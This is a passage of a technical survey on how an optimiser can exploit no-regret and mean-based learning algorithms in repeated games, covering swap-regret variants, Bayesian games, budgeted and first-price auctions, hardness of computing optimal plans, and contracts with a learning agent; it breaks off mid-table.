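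Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. In the abstract of the conference version, Deng and colleagues announced that they had constructed the best plan against a mean-based learner with three actions. In their revised text, they give no such construction and describe solving the control problem "even inefficiently, in finite time" as open. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) also lists finding the best plan as an open question. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method finds a nearly optimal plan in every game. They leave open the question of when short repeating plans come close to the best long-run payoff. Researchers have solved the problem for some families of games, including contracts with a learning worker.

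*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows how to compute the most an optimiser could earn from any no-regret algorithm, constructs an algorithm that yields this amount, and proves that in some games no mean-based learner yields as much. In the Top-then-Bottom game, for example, the no-regret condition alone would allow the optimiser 22/21, or about 1.05, per round if the learner played Left whenever the optimiser played Top and Right whenever it played Bottom. Against a mean-based learner, no path in the control problem earns more than 0.9.

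### Several learners

With two or more learners, the optimiser may not be able to guarantee even the Stackelberg value. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) examines what the learners do among themselves after the optimiser commits to a strategy. The usual extension of the Stackelberg value assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each plays a best response to the others.

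In D'Andrea's examples, the optimiser has only one action and two learners play a coordination game. One learner chooses T or B, and the other chooses L or R. Both earn 1 at (T, L) or (B, R) and nothing otherwise. Suppose first that the optimiser earns 1 at (B, R) and 0 at (T, L). Its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers. But two no-regret learners that start at (T, L) may stay there forever, leaving the optimiser with nothing, because neither learner gains by switching alone.

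A more cautious benchmark is the optimiser's lowest Nash equilibrium payoff, but this can also fail. If the optimiser's payoffs are changed to 0 at (T, L) and (B, R), 1 at (T, R) and −1 at (B, L), every Nash equilibrium of the learners' game gives the optimiser 0. D'Andrea constructs two no-regret learners that cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L), which gives the optimiser an average of −1/3 per round. Neither learner could have gained by replacing one of its actions with the other. They coordinate in two rounds out of three, but their average play is not a Nash equilibrium.

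Such patterns are correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on one another but no player gains by replacing one action with another. D'Andrea therefore defines the correlated Stackelberg value as

v_corr = max over α of min over Φ of u(Φ, α),

where Φ ranges over the correlated equilibria of the game that the learners play when the optimiser uses α. If all the learners have low swap regret, the optimiser can secure v_corr − ε per round by playing the best α throughout. In the cycling example, v_corr is exactly −1/3, so the learners there are as unhelpful as the theorem allows.

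If the learners only have low ordinary regret, the minimum must cover a larger set of patterns, those in which no player would gain by using a single action throughout, so the optimiser's guarantee is generally lower. Both guarantees hold for realized payoffs as well as expected ones. Neither measures how much more the optimiser could earn by changing its strategy over time to steer the learners towards a better pattern.

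### Players with budgets

Advertisers usually have a budget for the whole campaign, so money spent in one round can't be spent in later ones. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) shows that this changes the benchmark. In the paper's example, each player earns 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The optimiser also spends 3 whenever both choose A, and its budget is 1/2 per round.

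With a single mixed strategy, the optimiser can't afford A. The learner plays A only if the optimiser does so at least a quarter of the time, which would cost at least 3/4 per round. The best it can do is play B throughout and earn 1. But if it plays A for a sixth of the rounds and B for the rest, and the learner always best-responds, it spends exactly its budget and earns

1/6 · 3 + 5/6 · 1 = 4/3.

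Against a learner that responds at once, an optimiser can gain by switching strategies only if it has a budget. It does this by alternating between strategies that use more of the budget and ones that use less. Fikioris and colleagues call the best payoff it can get this way the Budgeted Stackelberg Equilibrium (BSE) value. They prove that an optimiser with k separate budgets needs at most k + 1 phases, so one with a single budget needs at most two.

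This plan works only if the learner adapts quickly to the switch. A mean-based learner in this example would still be relying on its old totals. The optimiser would then earn only 5/6 per round with these two phases, in either order, which is less than it earns by playing B throughout.

Budgets also make ordinary no-regret learning impossible. A learner must choose between spending now and saving for a better opportunity that may never come, and no algorithm chooses well on every sequence. Swap regret therefore can't serve as the test of safety either. Fikioris and colleagues instead ask whether any optimiser can earn more than BSE · T + o(T).

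They study two bidders who compete in repeated auctions, one of them an optimiser and the other a learner that uses pacing, a method common on large advertising platforms. The learner multiplies its value by a number λ to get its bid, and after each round it adjusts λ according to

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ρ − pₜ),

where ρ is its budget per round, pₜ is what it has just paid, and η is a small step size. It bids more after underspending and less after overspending. In second-price auctions, bidding a fixed multiple of its value is the learner's best response to any rival whose bidding does not change.

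The main theorem states that when η is of order T^(−2/3), the optimiser's expected total value is at most

BSE · T + O(T^(2/3)).

The theorem assumes that the learner's value is either zero or at least some fixed fraction of the optimiser's, which holds, for example, when values are whole numbers of cents. For some distributions that violate this condition, the optimiser's extra gain grows almost in proportion to T, though its average per round still goes to zero. The theorem also covers first-price auctions if the benchmark restricts the learner to pacing.

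In the proof, Fikioris and colleagues treat the optimiser's task as a control problem with a one-dimensional state, λ, which is all the optimiser needs to know about the learner. They bound the optimiser's future reward by a constant amount per remaining round plus a term that depends on the current λ. That term limits what the optimiser can gain by raising or lowering λ.

Even so, the optimiser gains from knowing how the learner adapts. Suppose both bidders have a budget of 1 per round and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both use the same fixed multiplier λ, each wins items worth 1/3 per round on average. The optimiser can raise its average to about 0.36 by bidding more than usual when its value is low. This raises the price the learner pays, and the learner responds by lowering its λ from 6 to about 4.8.

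In general games, no rule as simple as pacing is safe. In matching pennies, the optimiser earns 1 if the players' choices differ and 0 if they match. If the learner chooses without randomness, the optimiser can predict every move and earn 1 per round, twice the Stackelberg value. In their later paper on games, Fikioris and colleagues construct a randomized learner that never exceeds its budget and limits any optimiser to BSE · T + O(√T) in every budgeted game. If the optimiser divides the game into a limited number of stretches and plays a fixed mixed strategy in each, the learner also earns within O(√T) of what its best response within budget would earn on each stretch. This second guarantee rules out a learner that protects itself merely by harming the optimiser.

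In each round, the learner forecasts the payoffs and costs of its actions and plays the best reply within its budget. Its forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which it gives the same reply. The proof for swap regret groups rounds the same way. With a budget, however, the best reply is often a mixture of two actions, and the proportions can take any value, so there are infinitely many replies to group by. When the algorithm measures forecast errors, it therefore treats mixtures with similar proportions as nearly the same reply. With three actions per player and a learner's budget of 1/2 per round, the bound on the optimiser's extra gain, ignoring constant factors, is about 0.09 per round at 10,000 rounds and 0.009 at a million.

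## Games in which the learner has private information

Low swap regret holds an optimiser to the Stackelberg value when the learner has no private information. A buyer does have some, because it sees its value before it bids and the seller doesn't. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* models such situations as Bayesian games. In every round, chance draws one of C types, and type c comes up with probability p_c. Both players know the probabilities, but only the learner sees the draw. The optimiser picks a mixed strategy α, which cannot depend on the type. The learner's strategy β assigns a mixed action to every type, and each player's average payoff is

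u(α, β) = Σ_c p_c · u(α, β(c), c).

If β involves no randomness, it is a map from types to actions. With N actions and C types, there are N^C such maps. The Bayesian Stackelberg value is

V = max over α and f of u(α, f), where the map f is a best response to α.

A map from types to actions is a best response if it picks a best action for each type. As in games without types, the optimiser can secure V per round against any no-regret learner, up to a vanishing amount, as long as a slight change in its strategy can make the map it wants the learner to use strictly best.

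In the repeated sale, the buyer's type is its value and the optimiser's strategy is an auction. A map from values to bids is a bidding rule, such as "bid 1/2 at a value of 1 and nothing otherwise".

### A separate algorithm for each type

A buyer can keep its ordinary regret low by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each value. But these algorithms do not protect the buyer, even if each has low swap regret. In the counterexample, the seller charges either 0 or 1, and the buyer decides whether to buy before seeing the price. The item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer, with equal probability.

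If the seller uses one mixed strategy throughout, only the average price matters. An average of 1/4 always leads to a sale, while an average of 1/2 leads to a sale half the time. Either average earns the seller 1/4, and no other average earns more, so V = 1/4.

Now suppose the seller charges 0 for the first T/2 rounds and 1 for the rest, as in the two-phase auction. The buyer has only two actions, so any no-regret algorithm also has low swap regret, and exponential weights will do. As before, the buyer keeps buying to the end at a value of 1/2 and stops at 2T/3 at a value of 1/4. Each value now comes up half the time, so the buyer pays T/4 on average at the higher value and T/12 at the lower, and the seller earns T/3 instead of T/4. (The published proof has the buyer stop at 3T/4 and puts revenue at 3T/8, but the total for buying at a value of 1/4 reaches zero at 2T/3. The conclusion is the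 same.)

When its value is 1/2, the buyer buys in every round and would gain nothing by refusing in every round instead. Its swap regret at that value is therefore zero, even though it would gain by stopping at 2T/3, as it does when its value is 1/4.

Running one algorithm per type still limits the optimiser to the average of the Stackelberg values it would get if it could see the type. In the example, these values are 1/4 and 1/2, so the limit is 3/8 per round.

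A more elaborate algorithm also lets each type copy what another type does. Its limit is never higher and is 1/4 in the example, because a buyer that can copy what it does at other values satisfies the same conditions as a buyer in a truthful auction. But each type's choice now depends on the other types' choices in the same round, so the learner has to solve a system of quadratic equations every round. The 2022 paper gives no method that provably does so quickly.

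### Swapping whole maps

Polytope swap regret applies swaps to the learner's maps from values to actions, instead of to its separate actions. In the example, the buyer follows the map "always buy" for 2T/3 rounds and then "buy only when the value is 1/2" for T/3 rounds. Replacing the second map with "never buy" would save the buyer 1/2 in each of the last T/3 rounds in which its value is 1/2. The expected total saving is T/12, which equals the seller's earnings above the benchmark.

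The definition has to deal with learners that randomize. With two types and two actions, a strategy is a pair of numbers, the probabilities of buying at the low and the high value. These pairs form a square whose corners are the four maps. The strategy (1/2, 1/2) lies at the center, and the learner can produce it in two ways:

- by following "always buy" half the time and "never buy" half the time, or
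- by following "buy only at the low value" half the time and "buy only at the high value" half the time.

Both ways give the same payoffs, since only one value comes up in a round. However, a swap that replaces "never buy" with "always buy" turns the first mixture into buying every time and leaves the second unchanged. Polytope swap regret uses the decomposition that is most favorable to the learner. Let ρₜ(f) be the weight on map f in round t, and let π be a rule that replaces each map with another. Then

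polytope swap regret = min over ρ₁, …, ρ_T of max over π of Σₜ Σ_f ρₜ(f) · [u_L(αₜ, π(f)) − u_L(αₜ, f)],

where the weights in each round must reproduce the strategy that the learner actually used.

If this regret is o(T), the optimiser earns at most VT + o(T) in any Bayesian game. The proof is similar to the one for ordinary swap regret, but groups rounds by map instead of by action.

The learner can keep polytope swap regret low by treating each map from types to actions as a single action and running a standard no-swap-regret algorithm over all the maps. This gives regret of order √(TK log K), where K = N^C is the number of maps. With ten types and ten actions, K is 10 billion. Ignoring constant factors, the bound becomes useful only after about 230 billion rounds, and the algorithm has to keep track of every map throughout.

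### Why linear swaps are too weak

Linear swap regret does not require decomposing strategies. It allows only swaps that transform the learner's probabilities linearly, such as "at the high value, buy with the probability you use at the low value". In the sale above, this swap gives the full regret of T/12.

A learner needs low linear swap regret to prevent an optimiser from earning substantially more than the Stackelberg value. If some linear swap would have raised the learner's payoff by R, there is a game in which the optimiser earns a fixed fraction of R above that value. As in the converse for ordinary swap regret, the optimiser's payoff in this game is proportional to what the learner would have gained by swapping. This construction works only for linear swaps because a player's payoff must be linear in the other player's probabilities.

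Low linear swap regret is not sufficient, though. In the following example, the two types are equally likely, and the learner chooses A or B, earning 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. The optimiser uses a different action in each quarter of the game.

| Quarter | Learner's choices at types 1 and 2 | Right choices | Optimiser earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, A | 0.60 |
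| 2 | A, B | A, B | 0.73 |
| 3 | B, A | B, A | 0.58 |
| 4 | B, B | A, A | 1.12 |

Replacing the map "B, B" with "A, A" would gain the learner 1 per round in the last quarter, so its polytope swap regret is T/4. No linear swap gains anything. To see this for type 1, let g be the probability of choosing A after the swap. Linearity forces

g(B, B) = g(A, B) + g(B, A) − g(A, A).

The number of quarters in which type 1 chooses correctly is then

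g(A, A) + g(A, B) + [1 − g(B, A)] + g(B, B) = 1 + 2 · g(A, B),

which is at most 3, and type 1 already chooses correctly in three quarters. The same argument works for type 2.

The optimiser averages 0.7575 per round, while its best fixed strategy, an even mixture of its third and fourth actions, earns 0.74. The optimiser gains this small difference per round however long the game lasts. The example's payoffs come from a computer search.

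In 2022, researchers knew that low polytope swap regret was sufficient for protection and that low linear swap regret was necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* conjectured that low polytope swap regret was also necessary.

### A rival bidder as the optimiser

The optimiser in an auction can be a bidder instead of the seller. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, consider two bidders, a learner and an optimiser who knows the learner's algorithm and plans accordingly. The learner wins ties. The optimiser wants the learner to bid low so that the optimiser can win at a low price.

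If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, a mean-based no-regret algorithm is safe on any fixed grid of bids, meaning that no plan earns the optimiser more than the Stackelberg value plus o(T). Rubinstein and Zhao prove this by turning any plan into a fixed sequence of bids that earns the optimiser nearly as much and against which bidding zero is almost the learner's best response. The optimiser could therefore do about as well by drawing each bid at random from that sequence.

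A learner with a private value can lose much more. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose the optimiser values the item at 1, while the learner values it at 2 or 4 with equal probability. Bids are multiples of 1/2. If the optimiser bids 1/2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, a learner with value v bids 0 as long as

(1 − q) · v ≥ v − 1/2, or q ≤ 1/(2v).

The limit on q is 1/4 when the learner's value is 2 and 1/8 when it is 4. With q = 1/8, the optimiser wins an eighth of the time whatever the learner's value and makes a profit of 1/2 on each win, or 1/16 per round. With q = 1/4, it wins a quarter of the rounds in which the value is 2 and none of the others. This also earns an average of 1/16 per round, which is the optimiser's Stackelberg value.

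Now suppose the optimiser bids 0 for the first 3T/4 rounds and 1/2 after that. The learner wins many items for nothing in the first phase, so its total for bidding 0 is high. The total for bidding 1/2 catches up only at the end when the value is 2, and at 6T/7 when the value is 4. After the switch, the learner keeps bidding 0 and losing until that point. The optimiser earns T/16 from the rounds with a value of 2 and 3T/112 from those with a value of 4, for a total of about 0.089T, which is 43% more than the benchmark.

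If the learner's value were known to be 2, the same plan would earn exactly the Stackelberg value. The optimiser gains by changing its bids because no single mixed strategy suits both values. In the general construction, the learner's value can be 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2^m. The best fixed strategy earns at most 8/2^m per round, while a changing one earns on the order of m/2^m. The ratio between the two grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the highest value.

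Low polytope swap regret protects the learner in first-price auctions, as it does in every Bayesian game, and is somewhat easier to achieve there. There is always a best response in which the bid never falls as the value rises, so the learner can ignore all other maps from values to bids. With ten values and ten bids, this leaves 92,378 of the 10 billion maps, but more than 10⁵⁹ remain when values and bids run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

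Rubinstein and Zhao also proved most of the 2022 conjecture. Suppose a learner chooses its strategy using only the payoffs that each action would have brought, and its polytope swap regret grows in proportion to T. Then in some Bayesian game with the same types and actions for the learner, an optimiser earns more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T.

This result requires every type's probability to stay above some fixed level. A type that never occurs still distinguishes one map from another, so it can create regret that no optimiser can turn into profit. The proof also gives the optimiser one action per round and shows that suitable payoffs exist without constructing them. Some extra actions are unavoidable, since Rubinstein and Zhao describe a learner with high polytope swap regret that an optimiser can exploit only if it has more actions than in the original game.

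### Profile swap regret

Polytope swap regret is therefore too strict a test for a learner that faces one particular game. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found an exact test. They call a learner non-manipulable in a game if no optimiser can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, whatever the optimiser's payoffs.

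Their measure, profile swap regret, depends only on the average record of joint play:

φ = (1/T) · Σₜ xₜ ⊗ yₜ.

Here xₜ and yₜ are the learner's and the optimiser's strategies in round t, written as lists of probabilities, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The record shows how often each optimiser action coincided with each learner action at each type. It doesn't show the order of the rounds or which map the learner was following. To compute the regret, split the record into pairs of strategies with weights λₖ that add up to 1,

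φ = Σₖ λₖ · xₖ ⊗ yₖ,

and choose the split that makes the learner look best:

profile swap regret = T · min Σₖ λₖ · [max over x of u_L(x, yₖ) − u_L(xₖ, yₖ)].

The pairs need not correspond to actual rounds. Profile swap regret is always at least linear swap regret and at most polytope swap regret.

The four-quarter example shows how profile swap regret differs from polytope swap regret. The optimiser's first and fourth actions give the learner the same rewards. If they were a single action, leaving the optimiser with three, the record would be the same as if the learner had played "A, B" for half the game against an even mixture of the first two actions, and "B, A" for the other half against an even mixture of the first and third. Each map is a best response to the mixture it faces, so profile swap regret would be zero and no optimiser with these three actions could profit. Polytope swap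 regret would still be T/4. With four separate actions, the first and last quarters are distinct in the record, profile swap regret is also T/4, and the optimiser can earn its extra 0.0175 per round.

The proof that zero profile swap regret is equivalent to being non-manipulable is short. If profile swap regret is zero, the record is a mixture of strategy pairs in which the learner best-responds to the optimiser. The optimiser earns at most its Stackelberg value V in each pair, so it earns at most V on average. Conversely, if a record is not such a mixture, some linear function is higher at the record than at any such mixture, because these mixtures form a convex set. An optimiser whose payoff is that function earns more than its Stackelberg value.

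A learner can benefit from a non-manipulable algorithm even though an optimiser's gain is not always the learner's loss. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that for any learner whose profile swap regret grows in proportion to T, there is some optimiser against which it would have earned strictly more with a non-manipulable algorithm. Against other optimisers, the manipulable algorithm may earn more.

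### A hard benchmark and an efficient learner

Types make the Stackelberg value hard to compute. For any one map from types to actions, a linear program finds the optimiser's best strategy among those to which that map is a best response. Without types, the optimiser solves one such program for each of the learner's actions. With types, it may have to solve N^C programs, one for each map. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that, for some constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell whether the value is at least a given number or at most 1 − ε times that number. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the value in general. The proof encodes the problem of finding a smallest set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one of them. The result applies to general Bayesian games, but when selling to one buyer, the seller only has to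 compare the buyer's possible values as prices.

The same obstacle makes profile swap regret NP-hard to compute from the record of play. The Stackelberg value is the optimiser's highest payoff over all records with zero regret, so a quick way to measure how far a record is from having zero regret would also make it possible to approximate the value quickly.

Nevertheless, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues construct a learner that runs in polynomial time and keeps its record close to the set. They use David Blackwell's 1956 theorem that a player can steer an average towards a convex target if it has a suitable reply to every strategy of its opponent. Here a best response is always suitable. Blackwell's method normally requires a quick test of whether a point lies in the target, which the learner lacks.

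The learner works with a collection of linear conditions that includes every condition the target satisfies and some that it doesn't. In each round, it takes one condition and looks for a strategy that meets it whatever the optimiser does. A linear program finds either such a strategy or an optimiser strategy y* against which every reply violates the condition. In the second case, even the best response to y* violates it. Best responses always belong to the target, so the target doesn't satisfy the condition, and the learner rules it out along with many similar ones. None of these steps requires the learner to compute its own regret.

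Over T rounds, the optimiser's extra gain per round is at most of order √(d_L · d_O / T), where d_L and d_O are the lengths of the two players' lists of probabilities. With ten types and ten actions for each player, this bound is about 0.03 after a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The general algorithm for polytope swap regret would still have no useful guarantee after that many rounds.

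This learner needs to see the optimiser's strategy after each round and to know how its own payoffs depend on it. A learner that sees only what each of its actions would have earned cannot tell which game it is in. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a learner's polytope swap regret equals the highest profile swap regret it could incur in any game where it has the same options. It therefore needs low polytope swap regret to be safe in all of these games, and the general algorithm for achieving that takes exponential time. The auction-specific rules that Zhao studies avoid the exponential running time, but they limit only the seller's revenue and offer no general protection against a rival bidder.

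The learner could still run the efficient algorithm by treating each list of payoffs as an action of the optimiser. This works if the payoffs reveal the optimiser's strategy. In the four-quarter game they don't, because the first and fourth actions look identical to the learner. The learner would calculate a regret of zero while the optimiser earned more than its Stackelberg value.

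## How hard the best plan is to compute

Before the first round, an optimiser that knows both payoff tables and the learner's rule can work out what any plan would earn. Finding the best plan is much harder. Even two actions and 100 rounds give about 10³⁰ sequences of moves to compare. Deng and colleagues restated the search as a control problem, but gave no fast way to solve it.

The optimiser can compute the best plan more easily in small games. Exponential weights responds only to running totals, so the learner's state depends on how many times the optimiser has played each action, not on the order. For an optimiser with two actions, *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) arranges these states in a triangle. Row t contains the t possible states in round t, and each move leads to one of two neighboring states in the next row. The best plan is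 the path with the highest total payoff, which the optimiser can find by working backwards from the last row. Over 10,000 rounds, there are about 50 million states with two actions, about 170 billion with three, and more than 10³³ with ten.

A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the horizon and the size of the payoff tables. Three papers show that no efficient method finds a near-best plan in every game unless P = NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

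### From one lost round to a loss per round

The first result, in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, concerns a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The proof turns a network of one-way streets into a game. The optimiser has one action for each street, and the learner has two for each junction, one of which serves as an alarm. The optimiser earns 1 when it picks a street leading out of the junction the learner is playing, and its choice makes the learner play the junction at the far end of that street in the next round.

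Each departure from a junction also adds 0.85 to that junction's alarm. After two departures from the same junction, its alarm's total of 1.7 exceeds all others, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimiser earns nothing. With n junctions and n + 1 rounds, the optimiser can earn 1 in every round only by visiting every junction once and returning to the start. Deciding whether a network allows such a tour is NP-complete.

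This result shows only that it is hard to tell whether the optimiser can earn n + 1 or at most n, a difference of one round's payoff. Almost any optimiser would accept losing that much in total. The learner in the proof also lacks the no-regret property.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. Their learner uses exponential weights with learning rate η = 1/T^(1−α), for any constant α with 0 < α ≤ 1. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a reward within cT of the best plan's, for some constant c > 0. An efficient method can therefore lose an average of at least c per round, however long the game lasts.

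The optimiser in their proof again follows a tour, but repeats each step for many rounds so that the slower learner can keep up. Each step is worth 1 or 2, and the best plan follows a tour with nearly the highest total value. Finding a tour within about 0.1% of the highest value is already NP-hard, so the proof rules out only methods that come about that close to the best plan.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to mean-based learners in general. Their theorem covers any fixed rule that sets the learner's probabilities from the payoffs of all its actions, provided that

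γT = o(T^(1−ζ)),

where γ is the mean-based parameter and ζ is a positive constant below 1/2. In other words, γ must shrink faster than 1/T^ζ. Exponential weights with η = 1/√T meets this condition for every such ζ, because its γ is of order ln T/√T. The learner does not need to be no-regret.

The optimiser in this theorem may choose a mixed strategy in every round, while the benchmark is the best sequence of moves without randomization. Even with this advantage, no efficient method can guarantee a loss below cT. Randomizing makes the Stackelberg value easy to compute in games without private information, but it does not make it easy to find the best plan that changes from round to round.

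### Activating and harvesting vertices

The proof by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis starts from a network with N vertices. A set of vertices is independent if no edge joins two of them. For some fixed number r, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks that have an independent set of N/r vertices from networks in which no independent set has more than N/(128r).

In the game built from this network, the optimiser can play a setup move, activate a vertex or harvest one. The learner has a neutral action, a reward action and a local alarm for each vertex, and an alarm for each edge. The optimiser earns 1 if it harvests a vertex while the learner plays that vertex's reward action, and otherwise earns nothing. The learner's payoffs are as follows, with zeros for all actions that do not involve v:

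| Optimiser's move | Neutral action | Reward action of v | Local alarm of v | Alarm of an edge at v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 0 | −1/N | −3/(2N) | −3/(2N) |
| Activate v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harvest v | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Take three vertices in a row, A–B–C, and 9,000 rounds. The optimiser spends 3,000 rounds on setup, then activates A for 1,500 rounds and harvests it for 500. It can then activate C or B. The learner's running totals develop like this:

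| After | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Alarm A–B | Alarm B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,500 | −1,500 |
| Activating A | 500 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,500 |
| Harvesting A | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,500 |
| Then activating C | 0 | −1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Or activating B instead | 0 | 500 | −1,000 | 1,500 | 0 |

While the optimiser harvests A, A's reward action has the highest total, and the optimiser earns about 500. It can earn another 500 from C, because no edge joins A and C. If it activates B instead, the alarm for the edge A–B rises to 1,500 and the learner plays that alarm, so harvesting B earns nothing. The local alarms, which the table omits, stop the optimiser from harvesting any vertex for much more than 500 rounds after this much setup.

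The harder part of the proof is showing that no other plan does much better. More setup lowers the alarms again, so vertices joined by an edge can yield payoffs at different times. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis divide the game into stages in which setup grows by at most half. Within each stage, the vertices that yield more than a negligible payoff form an independent set. If the largest of these sets has s vertices, the plan earns at most about 6T · s/N. The argument uses only the cumulative weight the optimiser has put on each move, so it also applies when the optimiser randomizes.

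When the condition on γ holds, the periods in which two totals are too close to determine the learner's choice are short compared with the harvests, so the learner is predictable for most of each harvest.

If a network has an independent set of N/r vertices, some plan earns about T/(6r). If no independent set has more than N/(128r) vertices, no plan earns more than about T/(21r). An efficient method that came within T/(24r) of the best plan in every game would distinguish the two kinds of network, so the theorem holds with c = 1/(24r). The proof gives no value for r, and the loss per round may be tiny, but it is a large share of the best reward. The same bounds imply that no efficient method can guarantee even 29% of that reward in all these games.

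The optimiser could not earn this reward with a fixed strategy. The learner prefers the reward action of v to its local alarm only if the optimiser harvests v at most 1/(2N) times as often as it plays setup. The Stackelberg value is therefore below 1/(2N) per round, which approaches zero as the network grows. The best plan earns about 1/(6r) or more whenever the large independent set exists.

### Zero-sum games

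Good plans are easy to compute when one side's gain is the other's loss, because an optimiser that best-responds in every round falls short of the best plan's payoff by at most the learner's regret. The optimiser can earn more than the game's value V per round in two ways.

It can profit from the learner's slow start by playing a max-min strategy, which guarantees V against every reply, throughout the game. Exponential weights begins by choosing all m replies equally often, and the optimiser earns more than V until the learner has dropped the poor ones. If reply i gives the optimiser vᵢ per round, and moves change continuously instead of once per round, the optimiser's total is

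(1/η) · [ln m − ln Σᵢ exp(−ηTvᵢ)].

Suppose k replies hold the optimiser to V and the others give it more. As ηT grows, the total approaches

VT + ln(m/k)/η.

With four replies, two of them best, and η = 0.01, the gain above VT is about 69. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* shows that in continuous time, no plan that varies over time beats the best constant strategy, because the optimiser's total payoff depends only on its average strategy. Standard convex optimization finds the best constant strategy efficiently.

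The gain disappears if every reply is equally good against the max-min strategy, as in matching pennies, but the optimiser can still exploit the learner's delay. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the optimiser alternates between its two actions. In odd rounds, the learner's totals are equal and the optimiser earns nothing on average. In even rounds, the learner is more likely to play the reply that would have won the previous round. The optimiser has since switched actions, so it earns an average of tanh(η), which is about η when η is small, or about ηT/2 in total over T rounds. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the optimiser can earn at most ηT/2 more than the continuous-time optimum.

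Guo and Mu found that in two-by-two zero-sum games with rational payoffs and no dominant actions, a repeating pattern is optimal except for a short stretch at the end. For example, suppose one of the optimiser's actions shifts the difference between the learner's two totals by 1, and the other shifts it by 2 in the opposite direction. The pattern then lasts three rounds, because playing the first action twice and the second once returns the difference to its starting value. Best-responding in each round produces a cycle of the same length but a different overall sequence of moves.

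A learner cannot make both gains small by changing its step size. Lowering η makes it slower to drop poor replies, and raising η makes it react more strongly to the latest move. The gains are of order 1/η and ηT, whose product is always T. With T = 10,000 rounds, these quantities are 1,000 and 10 at η = 0.001, and 10 and 1,000 at η = 0.1. Setting η = 1/√T = 0.01 makes both 100, or √T. The optimiser's total gain then grows like √T, so its gain per round shrinks like 1/√T.

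*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends these rates to a broad family of learners that includes exponential weights and a version of gradient ascent. The paper also simulates rock-paper-scissors over 100 rounds. Playing the three moves equally often earned exactly the game's value, while alternating between two uneven mixtures with the same average earned more. With η = 0.1, the extra works out to about 0.37 against exponential weights and 1.11 against the gradient learner.

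Both gains also appeared in a game with 30 random actions per player, although the proven minimum for the alternating gain there is less than 10⁻¹⁸ · ηT. The patterns were much less clear when learners saw only the outcomes of their own actions.

### Hard games and ordinary auctions

The hardness results concern worst-case games, whose size grows with the horizon. In the proof for mean-based learners, a network with 100 vertices gives the optimiser 201 actions and requires more than 600 million rounds. The payoffs are finely balanced, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much they can vary randomly before the result fails. Assos and colleagues ask whether the running time must grow exponentially only with the number of actions of the player who has fewer, which would make games manageable when either player has few actions.

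A seller facing one buyer has a much easier task. A formula gives the schedule that captures nearly the full welfare from a mean-based buyer. If the buyer never overbids, a linear program gives the best falling reserve. With 100 possible values, this program has 200 unknowns and about 5,000 constraints, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Simple contracts with a learning worker also have enough structure for the best plan to be computed efficiently. But the best plan for selling to several buyers that never overbid is still unknown.

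Computational hardness does not reliably protect a learner, because an optimiser can profit without finding the best plan. A profitable plan can be as simple as the single switch in the Top-then-Bottom game. Low swap regret does protect a learner that has no private information. It also makes the optimiser's planning easy, because the best fixed strategy is then nearly the best plan.

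## Contracts for an agent that learns

For one large family of games, the best plan against a learner is known and simple. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) finds it for an employer who pays a worker by results.

### Paying for hidden effort

Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. The agent chooses how hard to work and bears the cost of that effort. The principal sees only the outcome, so pay can depend only on the outcome. Payments to the agent can't be negative, a condition called limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for a fee, and the agent would then choose the effort that maximizes the project's expected value minus the cost of effort.

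Suppose action i costs the agent cᵢ and brings the principal an expected reward of Rᵢ. A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share α of the reward, so the two sides expect

agent: αRᵢ − cᵢ,  principal: (1 − α)Rᵢ.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, explain the agent's choice with a graph. Each action is a straight line in α with slope Rᵢ, and the agent picks whichever line is highest. As α rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves to costlier and more productive actions. It switches from action i − 1 to action i at the breakpoint

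αᵢ = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) / (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁), with α₁ = 0.

This leaves out actions that are not best at any share. A principal who offers one contract forever should choose a breakpoint, because any share between two breakpoints pays the agent more than the lower breakpoint does for the same work. If the only outcomes are success and failure, the principal loses nothing by using linear contracts.

In the example of Guruganesh and colleagues, success is worth 1 and failure nothing:

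| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Share needed | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
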